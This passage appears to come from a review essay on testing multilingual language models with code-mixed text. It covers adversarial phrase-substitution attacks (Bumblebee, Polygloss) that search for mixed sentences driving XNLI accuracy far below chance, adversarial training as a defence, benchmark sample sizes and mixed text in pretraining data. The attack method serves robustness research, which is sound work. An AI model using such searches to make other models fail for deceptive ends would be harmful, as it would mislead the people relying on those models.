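XNLI scores also hardly depend on whether a model was trained on documents that contain two languages. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without such documents. Removing them badly damaged translation but lowered XNLI accuracy only from 46.3% to 45.6% in English and from 44.5% to 43.4% in German. This evidence is only suggestive, because guessing would score 33% and these models had little accuracy to lose.

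A model that does well on mixed language won't necessarily do well on each language separately. *Representativeness as a Forgotten Lesson for Multilingual and Code-switched Data Collection* (Doğruöz, Sitaram and Yong, 2023) cites a 2020 study in which speech recognisers that did well on mixed speech did poorly on single-language speech from the same corpus, and vice versa. HingRoBERTa similarly got better at matching English with mixed text while losing most of its ability to match English with Hindi.

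### Searching for the most damaging mixture

Labelled mixed text is expensive to collect, so Tan and Joty generated their own from XNLI. They used adversarial attacks, which search for changes to an input that make a model fail. For an English example with the correct label y, the attack looks for the mixed version x′ that maximises the model's loss:

x′ = argmax L(y, M(x_c)), over all candidates x_c in X

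M is the model, X is the set of mixed versions, and the loss L is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attack needs the model's output for each candidate but not its weights.

Tan and Joty wrote two such programs. Polygloss replaces single words, using bilingual dictionaries. Since a dictionary may list several senses, it keeps a replacement only if the word also appears in a full translation of the sentence. Bumblebee replaces phrases:

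1. Take translations of the English sentence into every language that the attack may use.
2. Link the words of each translation to their English counterparts and extract matching phrases.
3. Replace the first English phrase with its counterpart from each language in turn, and compute the model's loss for each result.
4. Keep the version with the highest loss and repeat step 3 for the next phrase.

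Bumblebee also applies a form of Poplack's equivalence constraint, rejecting replacements that would break the word order within a phrase.

In one example, the premise is *We didn't know where they were going* and the hypothesis is *We didn't know where the people were traveling to*. The Bumblebee attack replaced the end of the hypothesis with *les gens allaient*, French for "the people were going", and XLM-R's prediction changed from "follows" to "neither". Another successful attack put Russian and Swahili into the premise and Chinese into the hypothesis.

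The table gives accuracy on XNLI. For the random column, Tan and Joty chose among the same replacement phrases at random and averaged five runs.

| Model | Unmixed | Random mixing | Phrase attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 |
| XLM-R base | 74.06 | 65.19 | 3.53 |
| mBERT | 65.66 | 59.17 | 4.45 |
| Unicoder | 73.69 | 65.55 | 3.61 |

All the attacked scores are far below the 33% expected from guessing. A program that always answered "contradiction" would also score 33%, and no attack could lower its score, because its answer never changes. The attacked score therefore measures how easily a determined attacker can change a model's answers, not how much mixed text the model understands.

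Random mixing lowered scores by more than the table suggests. The unmixed scores are averages over 15 languages, but the mixed sentences all started as English, the language in which the models learned the task. Elsewhere, Tan and Joty give XLM-R base an unmixed score of 81.32, apparently its average for English and French. If its English score is at least that high, random mixing lowered it by at least 16 points, rather than 9.

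The phrase attack also worked on XQuAD, a question-answering test, although Tan and Joty mixed only the questions. XLM-R large's F1 fell from 75.64 to 35.32.

### The attacked score as a lower bound

Tan and Joty suggest that a model's score under attack can be a lower bound on how well it generalises to the kind of text the attack simulates. This holds for a single example if the candidates include a bilingual speaker's version of the sentence and the search finds the candidate the model handles worst, since the model can't then do worse on the bilingual speaker's version.

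But many real sentences are not among the candidates. Bumblebee normally keeps Hindi in Devanagari, while most people who mix Hindi with English type it in Latin letters. When Tan and Joty converted the Hindi replacements to Latin letters, XLM-R large's score under attack fell from 61.35 to 41.97. So 61.35 was not a lower bound even for the same kind of attack in another script. Real posts also have irregular spelling and slang. The search may also miss the worst candidate because it keeps only one version at each step, but this seems to matter less. With Swahili replacements, keeping three versions raised the attack's success rate only from 48.5% to 49.7%.

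Even where the bound holds, it may be far too low to be useful, because an attack with more languages has more chances to find an error. Suppose a sentence has ten phrases, and the model has an independent 2% chance of error on each mixed version. With one added language, the attack tries about 10 versions, and the model has a 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, chance of getting them all right. With 14 languages, the attack tries about 140 versions, and the chance falls to 0.98¹⁴⁰, or 6%. In both cases, the model gets about 98% of mixed versions right. Real errors are not independent, but XLM-R base's scores under the phrase attack follow a similar pattern.

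| Languages mixed into English | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| German | 55.42 |
| Spanish | 50.07 |
| Swahili | 38.54 |
| Hindi, Urdu | 29.12 |
| Spanish, French, Italian | 26.58 |
| Indonesian, Thai, Filipino, Vietnamese | 12.53 |
| All 14 other XNLI languages | 3.53 |

The word attack shows the same effect. XLM-R large scored 28.28 when Polygloss could choose from 13 languages and 8.76 when it could choose from 31.

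Almost nobody mixes 15 languages, so XLM-R large's score of 8.18 is very weak evidence of how it would handle text by an English-Spanish bilingual. The attacks with one added language are more relevant, but they still search for the worst case. Random mixing with one added language would give a better estimate of typical performance, but Tan and Joty report random mixing only for the full set of languages.

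The paper also cites earlier work in which a system that withstood attacks on word endings coped better with dialect text. This supports the more modest claim that robustness to artificial changes can carry over to natural variation, but it doesn't show that a score under attack is a bound.

### Training on mixed sentences

Tan and Joty's defence, code-mixed adversarial training, adds mixed-language examples to the training data without attacking the model during training. It first counts how often each language supplied words to earlier successful attacks. For each English training sentence, it then picks two languages at random, favouring those that appeared most often, translates the sentence into both, and gives each English phrase a 50% chance of being replaced by a translation. Each example gets nine mixed versions. The model is trained for one pass over the originals and mixed versions,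 which takes about as many steps as ten passes over the originals alone.

A comparison model was trained on the English sentences and their full translations into the same languages, so the two models differ mainly in whether their training sentences mix languages. The table gives accuracy for XLM-R base. "Saved attack" uses the mixed sentences the search found for the English-trained model, while "new attack" repeats the search against each model.

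| Training text | Ordinary XNLI | Premise and hypothesis in different languages | Swahili attack | Filipino attack | Saved attack, 14 languages | New attack, 14 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.06 | 66.09 | 38.54 | 36.96 | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| English and full translations | 77.25 | 72.01 | 50.53 | 44.37 | 29.44 | 7.04 |
| Mixed sentences added | 77.10 | 75.46 | 58.58 | 49.14 | 50.21 | 12.63 |

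The model trained on translations and the one trained on mixed sentences score almost the same on ordinary XNLI. But the model trained on mixed sentences is 3.5 points ahead when the premise and hypothesis are in different languages, and 8 points ahead under the Swahili attack. It is also ahead on Filipino, which was not among the languages mixed into its training sentences.

Some of the gain may come from relying less on repeated words, rather than from reading mixed sentences better. A model can do well on XNLI partly by checking whether the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, and mixing removes many of those repetitions. Tan and Joty argue that their training discourages this shortcut. Their model loses 1.6 points when the premise and hypothesis are in different languages, compared with 8.0 for the English-trained model, which supports their argument.

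Testing a repaired model only on old attacks can overstate its robustness. The model trained on mixed sentences scored 50.21 on the old attacks, but only 12.63 after a new search for attacks. Tan and Joty generated both the training mixtures and the attacks with the same phrase-matching method, so it remains unknown how much the training would help with sentences written by bilinguals. They also tried to remove language differences without mixing, by training the encoder so that a classifier could not identify the language, but this lowered accuracy on ordinary XNLI to 51.86%.

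### Altered meaning and unnatural switches

A model can get a generated sentence wrong because the program that mixed the languages changed the sentence's meaning. One of Tan and Joty's English hypotheses is *The lending fund doesn't get all the interest in some cases*. Bumblebee's Vietnamese-English version translates *interest* as *sự quan tâm*, which means attention or concern, not money paid on a loan. A model that changes its answer for that version may have understood it correctly. Tan and Joty acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the meaning stays the same. They found that the word-linking program often matched English *the* with the Chinese particle 的, which marks possession.

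Other generated sentences keep the meaning but switch in places where few bilinguals would. Sheth and colleagues cite evaluations in which people found only 60–65% of generated mixed text acceptable. Generated text can also switch unusually often. In CodeMixQA, Winata and colleagues asked a language model for natural Spanish-English questions, and the results change language at 33% of word boundaries, compared with 6% and 2% in two corpora of recorded speech. Those corpora include many sentences without any switch, so the real difference is smaller. Measures such as the Code-Mixing Index can't establish whether a text is natural, since Mazumder and Anil report that the popular ones correlate poorly with human judgements of acceptability.

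Text that bilinguals wrote themselves avoids these problems. But researchers then need a matched comparison to separate the effect of switching from the effects of slang, spelling and script, and they rarely have one.

### Why labelling benchmarks lack a matched comparison

GLUECoS and LinCE mostly contain posts and conversations that people originally wrote or spoke in a mix of languages. The words are labelled, but there are no single-language versions of the same sentences. Scores on these benchmarks can therefore rank models by how well they label mixed text, but can't show how much mixing lowers accuracy. Comparing an entity-recognition score on Spanish-English tweets with one on English news would not isolate this effect, because the genre, the names and often the labelling rules also differ.

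Comparing accuracy at switch points with accuracy elsewhere only partly isolates the effect of mixing, because different kinds of words occur at switch points. The Hindi-English tagging corpus in two scripts isolates the effect of spelling and script, not that of mixing.

Creating the missing sentences is harder for word labels than for questions. Translating a question usually leaves its answer unchanged, but translating a sentence can change which words need labels. Sally's *termino* is one verb, but its English translation, *I finish*, is a pronoun and a verb, which adds a label to predict. Entity labels are easier to keep. *My cousin Maria Lopez vive en Nueva York* has the same two entities in full English and full Spanish. Bilinguals could therefore translate an existing set of mixed tweets fully into each language and copy most of the entity labels, so named entities are the best place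 to start.

### What 130 test items can show

Many differences between scores on mixed text are too small to mean anything. In GLUECoS, Khanuja and colleagues tested inference on 130 Hindi-English items. mBERT scored 61.09% and their modified mBERT 63.10%. If another 130 items of the same kind replaced these, the score would change by chance, and the standard error measures by how much. For a proportion p and n items:

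standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.631 × 0.369 / 130) = 0.042

That is 4.2 points, about twice the gap between the models. The 95% range for the modified model is roughly 55% to 71%. Since the task has only two labels, the lower end is close to guessing.

This calculation slightly understates the evidence for the modified model, because both models answered the same items. An unusually hard set would lower both scores, so only the items on which the models disagree count. The gap amounts to between two and three items. In the case most favourable to the modified model, the models disagree on only three items and the modified one is right on all three. But when two equally good models disagree on three items, one of them will be right on all three a quarter of the time (2 × (½)³), so even this result would be weak evidence of an improvement.

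Khanuja and colleagues averaged five training runs, which reduces the effect of luck in training but not the effect of having only 130 items, because every run used the same ones.

A rough formula gives the number of items needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 7.84 × d / δ²

Here δ is the true difference in accuracy, and d is the share of items on which one result is right and the other wrong. If d is 0.15, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,900 items, and a 5-point difference takes about 470. The same formula applies when one model answers mixed and single-language versions of the same items.

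### Mixed text in the training data

A good score on mixed text would be stronger evidence of generalisation if the model had learned only from text in one language at a time. Web text contains some mixed sentences, so the score could come from practice with them instead. *Multilingual Large Language Models Are Not (Yet) Code-Switchers* (2023) concluded that models of its time had not learned to handle code-switching from multilingual training, and called for more mixed text in their training data.

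Shao and colleagues looked for bilingual text in web pages in English, German, Spanish and French. A program estimated the language of each sentence and picked out documents that seemed to contain both English and another language. Llama 3.3 70B then checked and sorted these documents. About 2% of the whole collection was bilingual. Of those documents, 14% contained translations, 72% were classed as "code-switching", and the other 14% combined unrelated text, such as an English article with a French notice about Flash Player.

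Shao and colleagues trained each of their models on 120 billion tokens in two languages. If the code-switching documents are of average length, they contain about 1.7 billion of those tokens. Few of these are in sentences like Sally's, because the category also covers forum pages with posts in two languages and English articles that quote or use a foreign term. But a program that judges whole sentences can mistake an English sentence with one Spanish noun for plain English. The amount of switching inside sentences could therefore be much lower or somewhat higher than the headline figure.

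The share of mixed-language documents also depends heavily on the language of the collection. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, found Chinese-English mixing in 0.4% of documents in an English web collection but in about 51% of those in a Chinese one. The mixing in the English documents was most often a Chinese term in brackets after its English translation, while in the Chinese documents it was mostly English words within Chinese sentences, often names such as *Microsoft*. The training data of a model trained on a large amount of Chinese web text will therefore include many Chinese sentences that contain English nouns.

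The two projects reached different conclusions about how much mixed-language training text matters. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 60 billion English tokens and 600 million Chinese ones, then repeated the training with every mixed document replaced by an unmixed one. Accuracy on two Chinese tests fell from 37.9% to 32.8%, and perplexity on Chinese Wikipedia rose from 40.5 to 66.0. Shao and colleagues found almost no change on similar tests.

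The amount of data may explain the difference. Chinese made up only 1% of the text in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so their model may have depended more on links with English. But removing mixed documents also removed half of the Chinese collection, probably including most of its pages on technology and science. Wang and colleagues controlled for adding new documents, but not for losing these topics.

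Neither project tested its models on mixed sentences, which would be the most direct way to find out whether a model can learn to combine languages from single-language text alone. Shao and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could run this test now, but they would first have to check how much mixing remains in the supposedly monolingual sentences. Another problem is that recent models may have learned from the items in published mixed test sets, because some of the tweets and labels have been public since 2014.

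### Whose mixing the tests cover

Most of the evidence comes from a few language pairs. Doğruöz and colleagues examined 68 code-switched data sets and found that most involve English. GLUECoS covers only Spanish-English and Hindi-English. Mazumder and Anil, whose survey covers 1,451 papers up to October 2026, report that English paired with an Indian language or Chinese dominates, while African pairs are rare. Mixed web text is also relatively plentiful for the dominant pairs, so models have probably been trained on more of it than for most other pairs.

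Doğruöz and colleagues argue that even a large data set for one language pair may not represent the people who mix those languages. They call a data set representative if it covers the full range of variation in a population. In the studies they cite, mixing varies with age, gender and proficiency, and between city and countryside. People also mix languages in formal settings, such as English and Malay in Malaysian courtrooms. Collections of tweets miss such settings, as well as people who rarely post online, including many children and older people.

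In an experiment to show that location matters, speech recognisers were trained on Mandarin-English conversations from Hong Kong or Singapore and tested on both. On the Hong Kong recordings, the error rate was 26.4% with local training data and 55.4% with data from Singapore. On the Singapore recordings, it was 32.3% with local training data and 65.8% with data from Hong Kong. Doğruöz and colleagues point out that Singaporean speakers also use words from Hokkien, another Chinese language, such as *lah* at the end of a phrase.

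These large differences show that a score from one place may not hold in another, but they don't show that different mixing patterns are the cause. The two corpora may also differ in accent, topic and recording conditions. Testing the recognisers on unmixed Mandarin and unmixed English from both places would help separate these causes.

A high score on a collection of Hindi-English tweets is evidence that a model handles such tweets well when they come from the kinds of people in the collection. Showing that it also does well with older speakers in a village, or with Swahili-English messages, takes further evidence.

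### A test of combining languages

A good test needs items that nobody can answer from the words of one language alone. Here is a constructed example, with the question of whether the blue box is in the kitchen or the garage:

*Ana left the red box en la cocina and the blue one en el garaje.*

The Spanish phrases mean "in the kitchen" and "in the garage". The English words describe the boxes and the Spanish words give the places, so a reader has to connect *the blue one* with *el garaje*. Each item would come in five versions: mixed, fully English, fully Spanish, mixed with the English words blanked out, and mixed with the Spanish words blanked out. The question would be the same in every version of an item, and it would be in English for half the items and in Spanish for the other half.

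The noun-replacement tests by Mohamed and colleagues already included both single-language versions, but several search benchmarks lack the fully translated version. The blanked versions are an additional control. The table shows how to interpret some invented scores on a test where guessing gives 50%.

| English | Spanish | Mixed | Mixed, one language blanked out | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
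| 92 | 88 | 90 | 51 | The model combines the languages |
| 92 | 60 | 75 | 51 | Weak Spanish could explain the loss |
| 92 | 88 | 78 | 51 | Mixing itself lowers accuracy |
| 92 | 88 | 90 | 86 | The items don't require both languages |

The test is most informative for models that are about equally good in both languages. In the second row, a moderate drop in score caused by mixing could go unnoticed, because the share of Spanish words alone might explain any mixed score between 60 and 92.

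The mixed sentences should come from bilinguals, preferably from private messages they agree to share and that are too recent to be in the model's training data. Other members of the same community would write the single-language versions, keeping the script, spelling habits and tone as similar as possible. Bilinguals who had not read the other versions would answer the questions, and researchers would discard any item whose answer differed between versions. For languages that people type in two scripts, the test would need each version in both scripts.

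With about 3,000 items, the test could probably detect a drop of 2 points. Mazumder and Anil recommend reporting single-language results and testing several models, and both would help here. A separate score for each age group and region would show whether the result holds across the community.

Passing this test in Spanish and English would show that a model can combine the two languages, but not that it generalised from single-language text, because its training data probably included many sentences that mix them. Testing for that generalisation requires a model with public training data and two languages that it handles well separately but that rarely appear together in the data. Researchers could find and remove the sentences that mix the two languages, retrain the model, and give both versions the same test.
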